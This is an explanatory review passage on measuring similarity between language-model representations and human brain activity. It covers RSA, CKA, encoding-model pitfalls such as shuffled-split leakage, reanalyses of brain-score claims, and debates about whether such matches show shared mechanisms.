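RSA and CKA were developed separately but are closely related. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA gives the same result as a version of RSA that uses squared distances, subtracts row and column averages from each table of distances, and compares the two tables by cosine similarity. Subtracting the averages removes the upward bias that made Ren and colleagues' cosines so high. In Williams's example with three stimuli and two systems that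 are as different as possible, CKA is 0, but RSA without the subtraction gives about 1/3.

If the distances between the dog and child sentences are squared distances, CKA is 0.97. So the same six numbers can give 0.5, 0.93 or 0.97, and a reader who sees only one of these scores needs to know how the researcher calculated it to tell how similar the two systems are.

CKA has its own weaknesses with brain data. The standard version is unreliable when there are many more units or voxels than stimuli, a problem addressed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). When many units respond at random, every pair of stimuli differs by about the same amount, so two random systems can appear to be organised alike. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*,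 found a further bias that arises because researchers can record only some of a brain's neurons.

### Is the information there, and is it organised alike?

The Transmitter article warns against confusing how well a network predicts the brain with how similar it is to the brain. A high regression score means that the network contains the information needed to reconstruct the recordings, whereas a high RSA or CKA score means that the two systems organise information in a similar way.

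Different measures can give very different scores for the same network and brain region. Suppose a network encodes 100 unrelated features of a sentence, all equally strongly, and a brain region encodes two of them. Without noise, a regression from the network to the brain region would predict the region's activity perfectly, while a regression in the other direction would explain only 2% of the variance in the network's activity. Because regression is asymmetric, a researcher has to state which system she is predicting from. CKA is symmetric and would be 0.14 in either direction.

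Which measure is better depends on the claim. Regression is better for testing whether a network carries information about who bit whom, because it can find that information even if it makes up a tiny part of the network's activity. RSA and CKA might miss it. But a successful regression doesn't show whether the roles account for as much of the network's activity as they do of the brain's, because regression can amplify a faint signal as much as needed.

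Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that CKA can also be understood as the average agreement between the best linear readouts of the two systems. But CKA still compares the whole arrangement and doesn't test whether a particular piece of information is present.

In *Mind over metrics*, Williams advises reporting several measures, since no single number can cover everything that might be alike or different. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, reports several. Its main analysis used RSA with Pearson correlation. Rank correlation produced virtually the same map of the brain, and CKA picked out the same main visual areas. Such agreement makes it less likely that a result depends on an arbitrary choice of formula,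 but it can't rule out a flaw in the stimuli or the recordings, which would affect every measure.

The table shows which of the four grades of claim each measure can bear on by itself.

| Measure | What a high score shows | Same in both directions? | Grade of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding model | The network's activity contains information that predicts the recordings | No | Prediction |
| RSA | The two systems treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike or different | Yes | Representation |
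| CKA | The two systems have a similar overall arrangement of stimuli, especially along the strongest directions of activity | Yes | Representation |

A representation claim based on RSA or CKA applies only to the kind of stimuli tested, as Fodor and colleagues showed when they held the words nearly constant. None of the measures can establish a mechanism claim or an intervention claim, because they all compare activity recorded without changing anything in either system. Doerig and colleagues describe encoding models and RSA as correlational, and the same is true of CKA.

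### Brain-Score and the 43 language models

Brain-Score is a set of public benchmarks for ranking networks. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, describe the vision version, which ranks networks as models of human object recognition. Each network gets scores for how well it predicts a wide range of brain recordings and behaviour. For brain recordings, the usual measure is the accuracy of a regularised linear regression, such as ridge regression.

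Shared tests make it harder for researchers to choose a dataset that favours their own network. But ranking networks also encourages people to treat the score as the goal, which Williams criticises. Malhotra and Bowers argue that how well a network predicts activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, is not a good measure of how similar the network is to that region.

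Schrimpf and colleagues brought this approach to language in 2021. They tested 43 models, from fixed word lists to transformers, on three existing sets of recordings:

| Recordings | Participants | Task | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | Reading short passages, one sentence at a time | 0.32 |
| ECoG | 5 | Reading 52 separate sentences, one word at a time | 0.17 |
| fMRI | 5 | Listening to stories of about five minutes each | 0.20 |

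They used only the parts of the brain that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. For each layer of each model, they fitted a linear regression to 80% of the stimuli, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this five times with different test stimuli. They then divided the correlation by the ceiling and reported each model's best layer. Hadidi and colleagues have since re-analysed the same recordings and dispute all three main conclusions, but those conclusions shaped much of the later research.

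One conclusion was that the best models predict almost everything predictable in the recordings. GPT2-xl did best overall, scoring close to 100% for the passages and the separate sentences. For the stories it scored 32%, equivalent to a raw correlation of about 0.06, or less than half a percent of the variance. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that stories may require a longer memory for context than the models had.

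They also concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. The models that predicted the next word better also gave better estimates of how long people spend reading each word.

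This claim goes well beyond what the measurements alone can support. Each brain score supports a prediction claim about one model, and the correlation shows that two properties of models tend to go together. A correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation in brain scores unexplained. The correlation could also have another explanation. A model has to learn a great deal about words, grammar and the world to predict text well, and any of that knowledge could raise its brain score even if the brain does not predict words.

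Schrimpf and colleagues also concluded that a model's architecture, its design before any training, contributes a good deal to the match. They tested the same models with their random starting weights, and untrained GPT2-xl still scored about 51% on average across the three sets of recordings. To check whether its large number of units could explain this, they gave each word a random list of numbers of the same length, and these lists scored below 15%. The untrained models also did well on a form of RSA, so the regression did not produce the match alone.

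Schrimpf and colleagues compared the design of new architectures to evolution, which may have given the human brain a structure that makes language easy to learn. But a network with random weights has learned no words or grammar. If it can get about half of the available score, either the transformer's design is already somewhat brain-like or the score reflects something much simpler than understanding language.

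## How much of the match survives when simpler explanations are ruled out?

Hadidi and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, April 2026) re-analyzed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, looking for simpler explanations of the reported brain scores. They found that some of the match came from how researchers had chosen their test data, and much of the rest came from basic facts about each sentence, such as its length and its place in the passage.

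### How shuffled splits leak information

Researchers can test an encoding model with a contiguous split, which holds out unbroken stretches of the recordings, such as entire passages. Schrimpf and colleagues instead used shuffled splits, which hold out scattered moments, so the second sentence of a passage may be in the test set while the first and third are in the training set.

Brain recordings made a few seconds apart tend to be alike, partly for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose a reader's attention drifts during one passage, so that her brain responds weakly to all four sentences. A regression that trains on the first and third sentences can learn that responses in this passage are weak, and then correctly predict a weak response to the second. This only requires the network's activity to be similar for neighbouring sentences. GPT2-xl's activity is similar because the sentences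 in a passage share a topic and the model processes each one together with those before it. If the whole passage is in the test set, the regression can't learn from neighbouring sentences.

To find out how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains only information about which moments are close together in time. They gave each sentence a list of numbers, with a 1 in that sentence's position and 0 everywhere else, then blurred each list within its passage. With two passages of three sentences each, the second sentence's list might change from (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0). It now overlaps with its neighbours' lists but not with any list from the other passage, so this time-only model is bound to score zero with contiguous splits.

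With shuffled splits and the plain regression that Schrimpf and colleagues used, the time-only model predicted all three sets of recordings about as well as GPT2-xl, or better. Hadidi and colleagues then tried to improve GPT2-xl's predictions by averaging or summing the activity for all the tokens in a sentence, instead of taking only the last token's, and by switching to ridge regression. GPT2-xl still did not predict any of the three sets significantly better than a model that was given no words.

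Two models can score equally well while explaining different parts of the recordings, so the researchers also measured the overlap. They fitted a regression with both models together and calculated

$$\text{share accounted for} = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{network}}}$$

where each $R^2$ is the share of variance that a model explains in the test data. Suppose GPT2-xl explains 5% of the variance, the time-only model 6%, and the two together 7%. GPT2-xl then adds one percentage point to the simple model, which is a fifth of its own 5%, so the simple model accounts for the other 80%.

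In the real data, the time-only model accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-xl explained in the passages, over 50% in the separate sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. Some of this overlap is probably a response to language rather than an artefact, because sentences in the same passage are also alike in content. These recordings offer no way to separate the two.

Shuffled splits raised some layers' scores more than others. In the passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-xl scored best with shuffled splits, and the middle layers scored best with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens. The pattern also reversed in the stories for two of the three ways of combining tokens, but not in the ECoG recordings. A researcher asking which layers most resemble the brain could therefore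 have got opposite answers from the same scans.

Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, and only one clearly reported it. A reader could not have spotted the flaw from the size of the effect, just as with the animal experiments that lacked blinding.

### What happened to Schrimpf's three conclusions

The initial conclusion was that the best models predict nearly all the predictable variation in some brain recordings. That result came from shuffled splits of the training and test data, on which a model with no information about the words does equally well, so it is no longer good evidence about language.

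Schrimpf and colleagues also reported that models that are better at predicting the next word are better at predicting brain activity. Hadidi and colleagues retested 36 of the original models, using the published word-prediction scores. With contiguous splits and the best way of combining tokens for each model, the correlation was significant only when they included two fixed word lists, which do poorly at both tasks. Among the other 34 models, which take context into account, it was not significant in any of the three datasets.

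Schrimpf and colleagues had also reported that models which read only from left to right, like GPT-2, matched the brain better than models which also use the words that follow. This lead was no longer consistent with contiguous splits. Part of it came from using the last token's activity to represent the whole sentence, which suits left-to-right models because only their last token can draw on the entire sentence. In the passages, 51.1% of the comparisons significantly favoured left-to-right models with this method, but fewer than 10% did with any other. A model's rank on one set of recordings also predicted little about its rank on another once the word lists were excluded.

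The third conclusion, that the transformer's design is already somewhat brain-like before training, held up worst. To test it, Hadidi and colleagues needed a second simple model, one that could still score above zero with contiguous splits.

### Position and word rate

This second model contains only position and word rate. For the passages, it uses each sentence's position in the passage and word count. For the separate sentences, it uses each word's position. For the stories, it uses the number of words in each two-second stretch and a signal that rises at the start of a story and then levels off.

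For trained GPT2-xl on the passages, the simple features also included GloVe, which assigns each word the same list of numbers in every context. The table shows the share of GPT2-xl's predictions that the simple features accounted for.

| Recordings | Time-only model, shuffled splits | Simple features, contiguous splits | Simple features, contiguous splits, untrained GPT2-xl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (fMRI) | Over 80% | Over 85%, with GloVe | Over 98% |
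| Separate sentences (ECoG) | Over 50% | Over 80% | Over 98% |
| Stories (fMRI) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Over 98% |

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain how a network with random weights can carry information about a sentence's position and length. GPT-2 adds a list of numbers to each token, and every token in a given position gets the same list. These lists are random before training, but because they are shared, sentences at the same place in different passages produce similar activity. The activity also reflects sentence length, because the nonlinear step in the first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. Each token therefore adds a small positive amount, and the sum over a sentence grows with its length. Schrimpf and colleagues' control, which gave each word a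 random list, could not have revealed the role of position because a word's list was the same wherever the word appeared.

Adding untrained GPT2-xl as a predictor alongside position and word rate did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel, electrode or brain region. So the high scores of untrained networks give no reason to think the transformer's design resembles the brain's.

Adding trained GPT2-xl to the simple features significantly improved prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and results were similar for three other language models. But the simple features included GloVe, which, unlike sentence length, holds information about word meaning, so any part of the match that GloVe explains may well concern language. Position and word rate accounted for only about 55% of what GloVe explained.

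A word's position in the sentence can also be a proxy for linguistic processing. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the team that first published them interpreted this rise as a sign that the reader was building up the sentence's meaning. A simple ramp that increases with word position predicts the rise well, but so would a correct theory of how people build up meaning. The analysis shows that these recordings aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

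Small samples also put GPT2-xl at a disadvantage, because a regression with 1,600 units per layer can fit noise more easily than one with a handful of features. So the figures of 80% and 85% are probably somewhat too high. The figure for the stories is the least reliable, because GPT2-xl explained so little there that the formula divides by a number close to zero.

### Nastase's reply

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed a preprint of the work in *Open reviews* in June 2025 (Nastase, 2025). He called it "unequivocally correct" about certain errors in earlier research, but feared that readers would use it to dismiss encoding models altogether. He checked well-known studies, including several of his own, and found that they had used contiguous splits or tested on separate stories. He concluded that most published work does not make this mistake.

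Second, he said the three sets of recordings are small and "weird", since two use only isolated sentences or very short passages. He also suspected that Schrimpf and colleagues' choice of brain areas might favour simple models. Areas that respond more to sentences than to nonwords may be uniformly active whenever someone reads, whereas an encoding model needs activity that varies with the content.

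He also pointed out that other researchers had found the link between word prediction and brain scores in larger samples. Caucheteux and King found it in fMRI recordings from about 100 people and in magnetic recordings from 95. Antonello and Huth found it in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories.

The leak is a general hazard, even if most researchers avoid it, and is not limited to small, odd datasets. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for building encoding models, compared the two kinds of split on two other collections of fMRI recordings, Narratives and Little Prince. Shuffled splits gave substantially higher scores on both. Removing the moments next to the boundary between training and test data lowered the scores a little further.

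Hadidi and colleagues concede most of Nastase's argument in the published paper. They found 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had shuffled its data. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets they analysed and say that the word-prediction result could fail there without failing across the field. They consider the evidence on that link elsewhere mixed but leaning positive. They also accept that position and word rate might do unusually well in the brain areas they studied. They softened the title as well, from "illusions of alignment" in the preprint to a statement that spurious alignment "can emerge" in the final version.

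The two sides now disagree about rather little. Both accept that shuffled splits are unreliable for recordings like these, and neither claims that the three sets are enough to determine whether models that predict words better also match the brain better.

### Letters and sounds

A contiguous split removes one kind of false match, but not the kind that arises when two properties of the language itself are correlated. In Toneva's example, text-only models predicted activity in the auditory cortex through word length. The original experiment shows how researchers can test for this.

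In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) used fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same stories. For each scan of roughly two seconds, they counted the letters and words and measured how much word length varied. They then fitted a regression from these measures to a model's activity and subtracted its predictions, which left a remainder with no linear relation to the measures. Finally, they tested how well this remainder predicted brain activity for a story they had not used for fitting.

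Three text-only models predicted activity in listeners' early auditory regions very well. Removing the counts eliminated nearly all of this match.

Removing the number of letters alone reduced the models' match with the auditory regions by somewhat more than 30%, and removing the number of words reduced it by more than 25%. The match disappeared almost completely only when the team removed all the counts. Toneva later wrote that the match "immediately vanished", which is slightly stronger than the result for any single property.

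With the same procedure, text-only models did much better in the brain regions that process language at a later stage, keeping most of their match whether people were reading or listening. By contrast, models trained on recorded speech kept a good part of their match with the auditory regions but lost all of it in the language regions once the researchers removed simple features. Correcting for letters and words can therefore distinguish a shallow match from a more interesting one, and the match between text-only models and language regions survived this correction. It was not tested against a correction for position, which Hadidi and colleagues found very important in other recordings.

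### Predicting the brain in an unfamiliar language

Translation changes the sounds, spelling and length of words, and often their order, but keeps most of the meaning. If an encoding model fitted to speakers of some languages can predict the brain responses of people listening to another, the properties that differ between the languages can't explain its success.

De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues tested whether a mapping from language models to the brain carries over to new languages, using 21 languages (*A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, *Nature Neuroscience*, November 2026). They used multilingual models, which give similar activity for sentences that mean the same in different languages. They fitted a regression to predict activity in people's language areas, recorded as they listened to passages in their native languages, from the models' activity.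 They left one language out of the fitting, then applied the regression unchanged to speakers of that language. In the preprint, the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity was about 0.22 for left-out languages, compared with about 0.23 when they trained and tested the regression within one language.

In a second, even harder test, the team fitted regressions to existing brain recordings of English speakers, some of whom had only read separate sentences, and used them to predict the brain responses of people listening to passages in nine new languages. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues' 2025 conference abstract, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, reports that the predictions worked too, and that word length and word frequency did not explain the transfer.

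Information from neighbouring moments can't leak from one person's scan into another's, so the time-only model would fail here. Position is harder to rule out in the first test, because brain activity might rise at the start of any passage in any language. Position is less likely to explain the second test's result, at least for regressions fitted to separate sentences, which aren't part of a passage.

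Nastase's April 2025 entry in *Open reviews* also covers a preprint of this study. He found the results compelling overall but questioned several choices. The team had excluded people whose brain activity did not correlate with that of others who heard the same passage, which he thought might amount to two thirds of the original data. They had then averaged the remaining data for each language into a single signal for all of its language areas. He also could not tell how the team had randomised the recordings for its baseline. Shuffling the scans would destroy the similarity between neighbouring moments and make the comparison unfair, so he recommended shifting the whole recording in time instead.

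He also doubted that the 0.22 and the 0.23 were comparable. A regression fitted to all the other languages has far more data to learn from than one fitted to a single language, so the similar values don't show that nothing is lost between languages. De Varda and colleagues revised the paper before publication, so these points may matter less for the final version. None of them obviously explains how a regression could succeed by accident on a language it wasn't fitted to.

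The correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.22 means that the model explains about 5% of the variance, even after averaging, and each language had only two or three participants. But a second group, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), obtained a similar result in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*. They fitted encoding models to the brain activity of people who heard a story in English, Chinese or French, then used the models to predict the brain activity of people who heard the same story in one of the other languages.

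### Is the match specific to human language?

If position, sentence length and a flexible regression were enough to explain the match, a network trained on something other than language should match the brain as well as a language model does. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared language models with three transformers trained on protein sequences. Like some of the language models, these had been trained to fill in missing items. The protein models' brain scores were at most 0.03, while the weakest language model scored 0.23.

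The gap is large, but it is weaker evidence than the title implies. The recordings cover some of the passages that Schrimpf and colleagues used. Parra divides them into fifths but does not say whether each passage stayed within one fifth. If passages were split across fifths, a language model could benefit from the leak by representing sentences on the same topic similarly, but a protein model could not, because it cannot recognise the topic. A protein model's vocabulary is also mostly letters that stand for amino acids, so it is unlikely to make sense of an English sentence for any purpose.

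In a later, better-controlled experiment, *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small GPT-2 models from scratch, five on simple English stories and 20 on four kinds of computer code. All had the same design and token vocabulary. Parra kept passages and stories whole in the test data, but randomly divided a set of 1,000 sentences. The table shows the correlation with the recordings, averaged over all layers and not corrected for noise.

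| Recordings | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages (243 sentences, fMRI) | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 sentences (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Stories (fMRI) | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Separate sentences (ECoG) | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Networks trained on code matched the brain data almost no better than untrained networks with random weights. Training on English clearly helped in the first two datasets, but its lead over code was too small to be reliable in the stories and absent in the ECoG recordings. Even where English helped, the untrained networks did surprisingly well. On the 1,000 sentences, they reached a correlation of 0.274, more than four fifths of the English models' 0.325, so the English models' score is hard to interpret without that baseline.

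Parra also tested what the models had gained from English. Replacing every content word in the training stories with an invented word did not lower the match with the passages, and neither did shuffling the word order. With only three models in each condition, the tests could have missed a small effect, but the results make it doubtful that the match in such small models depends on knowing what particular words mean. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the cross-language results, although de Varda's models were much more capable and had learned from many languages.

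Results from larger sets of natural speech are also mixed. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, tested eight language models on brain recordings of people watching films or listening to stories and a podcast. The data were split into contiguous blocks for training and testing. Most of the models predicted brain activity to some extent. Jia compared each result with the best of several controls, including random features that changed over time as smoothly as the real ones. In two of the three datasets, 67 of the 432 combinations of model, layer and measure (about 16%) beat their best control.

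This is a strict test, since the best of many controls will sometimes score highest by luck. Some controls also retain much of the language. One used the model's activity with the tokens in the wrong order, and another cleared the context at the start of each sentence. A result that doesn't beat these controls may still depend on the words. But 16% is low enough to suggest that the part of the match that depends on a model's full processing of a text appears in only some people and recordings.

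### Which prediction claims stand

The evidence still supports the basic claim that a trained language model's activity contains information that predicts how people's brains respond to language. The predictions extend to new stories and, with multilingual models, to languages not used to fit the regression. The cross-language results are the best evidence because they rule out more alternative explanations at once than the other results do. They also make it likely that some of the shared information concerns meaning, though it is still unclear how much of it goes beyond the meanings of individual words.

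The claims that language models predict nearly all of the explainable activity and that untrained transformers are brain-like do not hold up. The link between word prediction and brain score failed in the recordings that made it famous, but it has reasonable support in larger ones, so it is probably real. Claims that one layer or type of model matches the brain better than another are less reliable, unless the ranking holds with contiguous train-test splits and more than one way of combining tokens.

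For any new brain score, the useful figure is how much the trained network improves prediction beyond position, word rate and an untrained copy of the same network. In the recordings researchers have checked this way, the improvement ranges from nothing to roughly half of the raw correlation.

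## Does a match that survives show a shared mechanism?

Suppose a trained network predicts brain responses to new stories clearly better than sentence length, word position or an untrained copy of the network does. The network and the brain might still not share a mechanism, because two systems can produce similar activity by different steps.

One system might find the biter in "the dog bit the child" from the verb and the word order, while another ignores word order and picks whichever noun more often bites things. Each has a unit that switches on when the system identifies the dog as the biter. Dogs do most of the biting in ordinary text, so the two units switch on for nearly the same sentences and predict a brain recording about equally well. They would differ only on sentences like "the child bit the dog", where the second system would still identify the dog as the biter.

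Regression can hide further differences. Suppose that one network has a unit $a$, which signals that the dog is the biter, and a unit $b$, which signals that the sentence is passive. A second network has neither, but its two units carry their sum and difference, $u = a + b$ and $v = a - b$. If a brain region responds only to $a$, a regression can predict it from the first network by using $a$ alone, and from the second by calculating

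$$\frac{u + v}{2} = a$$

The two predictions are identical. The penalty in ridge regression limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

A match can still be evidence of a shared mechanism. By Bayes' rule, as with animal tests, the strength of that evidence depends on how often systems with different mechanisms would also match. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network has a 20% chance of sharing a certain mechanism with the brain. Networks that share it match the brain 95% of the time, and networks that don't still match 80% of the time because they learned from the same kind of text. A match then raises the chance of a shared mechanism only to 23%. If the researchers chose sentences on which only 10% of networks without the mechanism would match, a match would raise the chance to 70%.

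### The dispute between Nastase and Murphy

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that language models and the human brain have arrived at a similar solution to language. In both, a pattern of activity across many units carries sound, grammar and meaning together, and no single unit stands for a word or a rule. They also argue that both learn from context how to use words. They disagree with linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, who hold that the mind combines symbols according to rules.

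Goldstein and colleagues compared Whisper, a network that turns speech into text, with electrode recordings from about 100 hours of natural conversation. Whisper's activity at an early, acoustic stage best predicted activity in brain areas involved in hearing and articulation, while its word-level activity best predicted activity in higher-level language areas. Both kinds of Whisper activity predicted the recordings much better than phonemes or parts of speech did.

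Nastase and colleagues accept that a successful encoding model doesn't by itself show that the brain uses a similar design or algorithm, and they list some large differences. A person would need thousands of years to read the text that newer GPT models trained on. A transformer also keeps exact access to thousands of earlier tokens, whereas a listener has to condense what she hears before the next words arrive. They defend the narrower claim that the brain and the model share a representational format, a distributed code with many dimensions.

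Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, agrees with Nastase and colleagues that the cortex doesn't have a separate box for each language function. He also accepts that a match can constrain hypotheses about mechanisms, but he argues that it can't identify a mechanism on its own because the evidence is compatible with more than one. He objects that Nastase and colleagues move from a match to "shared computational principles" and end by calling language models a "fully mechanistic model" of language, despite their own caveat.

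The phrase "fully mechanistic model" is easier to defend than Murphy allows. A language model is a complete mechanism for producing language, because researchers can inspect every step, and its success shows that a system can produce fluent language without built-in grammatical rules. The brain may still do it some other way. But Nastase and colleagues also conclude that the models owe their success to the same computational principles that govern biological brains, and Murphy's objection to that claim is sound. Nastase and colleagues themselves point out that distributed codes occur almost everywhere in the brain, including the systems for vision and movement. Since this format is not specific to language, we can't learn much from it about how the brain works out who did what to whom in a sentence.

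They also warn that decoding a grammatical relation from a network's activity doesn't show that the network computes with that relation. The same caution should apply to brains. If a regression links a language model's features to brain recordings, the brain may carry that information without using it as the model does.

A review, *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), treats the match as intermediate evidence, between a correlation and a demonstrated mechanism. That seems right if it means a match can rule out some hypotheses, but researchers would need to know much more about the brain to narrow them down to one. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* cites a 2016 survey by Tremblay and Dick to show that language neuroscientists have not agreed on how to define even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best-known language regions.

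### Picking the right model out of twenty

Researchers often compare several networks and treat the one with the best score as the most brain-like. To test this method, they need data from a source whose workings they already know. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (NeurIPS 2025) reported such a test, using 20 vision networks and 4.5 million human judgments about which object in a set was the odd one out.

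The researchers first fitted a linear transformation to each network so that it predicted people's choices and its own choices were about as variable as theirs. They then generated artificial choices from one network at a time and fitted all 20 networks to those choices. If the best score identifies the right network, the network that generated the choices should score best.

Even with millions of artificial choices, the network that generated them fit best less than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the scores carry a good deal of information about the source. The errors came mainly from the linear transformation, which changed how the networks arranged the objects.

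The 80% comes from simulated choices, so it doesn't apply directly to brain scores. Brain recordings provide many measurements for each stimulus, which might make networks easier to tell apart. But comparisons with real brains are harder in other ways. Language researchers often have recordings for only a few hundred sentences. Also, the right answer was always among the 20 candidates in the simulation, but no existing network is a brain, so the winner of a real comparison is only the best of the networks that someone happened to include.

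### Do networks reproduce the brain's organisation?

A network could also match one brain region for the wrong reasons. Suppose that region A responds to videos much as region B does, but very differently from region C. Two networks each match region A with a score of 0.5. The first also scores 0.45 on B and 0.1 on C, while the second scores 0.1 on B and 0.45 on C. Only the first network is like region A in being much more similar to B than to C.

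*Only Brains Align with Brains* applied this test to a wide range of vision models and fMRI recordings of people watching short videos. Very different models looked equivalent on the usual scores for single regions. The patterns across regions were highly stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them, and models with equal scores differed sharply in their patterns. The researchers conclude that the usual scores may be enough for choosing a tool to predict brain activity, but that claims about similar computation need stronger evidence. A model that passed their test could still process videos by different steps than the brain does, though passing would rule out some of the possible differences.

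Jia included a similar test for language in L-PACT, a series of four gates that a model must pass before he calls it aligned with the brain. He tested six language models on three main sets of recordings, and none of the 146 cases on which he made a final decision passed any of the gates.

| Gate | What it requires | Looked positive before the full controls | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The model predicts new recordings better than simple features and the best control | 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive correlation; 196 beat the simple features | 0 |
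| Relational | The model reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain areas better than the best control | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
| Mechanism stripping | Removing one kind of information from the model, such as grammatical dependencies, harms prediction of the matching brain activity in particular | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |
| Reliability | The model comes close enough to the agreement between brain recordings | 809 reached at least a quarter of that agreement | 0 |

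Jia also ran positive controls to check that something could pass the gates. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four. In Brain Treebank, a set of electrode recordings of people watching films, brain activity from one run passed the relational gate when used in place of a language model. But in recordings of people listening to a podcast, one person's brain did not pass overall as a model of another's. Jia didn't test any real brain on all four gates, so we don't know whether one would pass.

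Of the 146 cases, 134 come from one set of magnetic recordings, which also supplied most of the relational comparisons. The successful control with a real brain came from a different dataset, Brain Treebank, so it doesn't show that the relational gate could detect a true match in the magnetic recordings.

A bigger problem is that the models predicted so little. Only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive correlation, so at least 161 of the 196 that beat the simple features had a correlation of zero or below. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, got better results from some of the same recordings, with significant predictions in both the podcast recordings and part of Brain Treebank. If a model can't predict the recordings in a given analysis, its failure at the later gates adds little information. Under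 Jia's rules, all 4,320 mechanism-stripping comparisons failed because no case had passed the predictive gate.

L-PACT is useful as a list of tests that a claim about mechanism should pass, but the result is weak evidence against shared mechanisms. Jia says it is not a verdict on language models in general, and the largest model he tested has only 1.7 billion parameters.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

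Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose using the differences between individual brains as the standard for how similar a network must be to a brain. Turing's original test required that a machine's behaviour pass for a person's. Theirs also requires that the network's internal activity differ from a brain's no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

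A researcher first chooses a measure of distance, $\mathcal{M}$. With $X_i$ as the recordings from individual $i$ and $X_m$ as the network's activity for the same stimuli, she collects two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{brain}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The network passes if its distances from people are not systematically larger than people's distances from one another and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets. If people differ from one another by 0.40 to 0.50, a network that differs from them by 0.42 to 0.49 would pass, and one that differs by 0.70 would fail.

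The similarity between individuals is often an easier standard than the noise ceiling, because a noise ceiling based on repeated recordings of the same individuals is typically higher. Networks already reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in a late visual area of macaques, but they fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates and in RSA comparisons with fMRI recordings of people listening to sounds. Feather and colleagues therefore want harder benchmarks in vision rather than further small gains on the old ones.

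A common standard would be an improvement, but this one has weaknesses. A small study makes it too easy to find no significant difference. With three animals and a symmetric measure, there are three distances between animals and three between the network and the animals. Even if all three of the network's distances are larger than all three between animals, a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 1 in 20, or 0.05. That is not below the usual threshold, so the network still passes that part of the standard. Only the requirement that its distances are not systematically larger can then rule it out.

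The standard also becomes easier to meet as the recordings get worse. Two people's brains presumably understand a sentence by much the same mechanism, so if their recordings look quite different, the measurements are probably insensitive. A network that differs from each person as much as they differ from each other has then met a low standard. Feather and colleagues place their comparison of internal activity at Marr's algorithmic level, but most of the measures they discuss compare only representations, not processing steps.

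### What drives the match?

If language models predicted the brain because both go through the same stages of processing, early layers should best predict areas that handle early stages, and late layers should best predict areas that handle later ones. Yang, He and colleagues tested this in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), using fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own languages. The models predicted activity in widespread regions that were largely similar across the three languages, but the pattern of predicted regions hardly changed from layer to layer.

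Model activity that reflected a word's context did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word lists, although it explained some additional variance. Yang and colleagues also checked two popular explanations of why some layers score higher than others: how well the model predicts the next word and how far each layer compresses its information. Neither followed the pattern of brain scores across layers. They conclude that the match mostly reflects information, such as word meaning, that the model preserves from one layer to the next.

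This weakens the case for shared stages but doesn't refute it. If every layer preserves the information that predicts the brain, comparing layers is a poor way to detect stages. The researchers also averaged the scans within 416 large regions, which could hide finer differences. Earlier studies found that deeper layers better predicted higher-level areas. The Whisper result also shows a clear progression. But a network that turns sound into words would show some progression from auditory areas to language areas even if its intermediate steps were nothing like the brain's.

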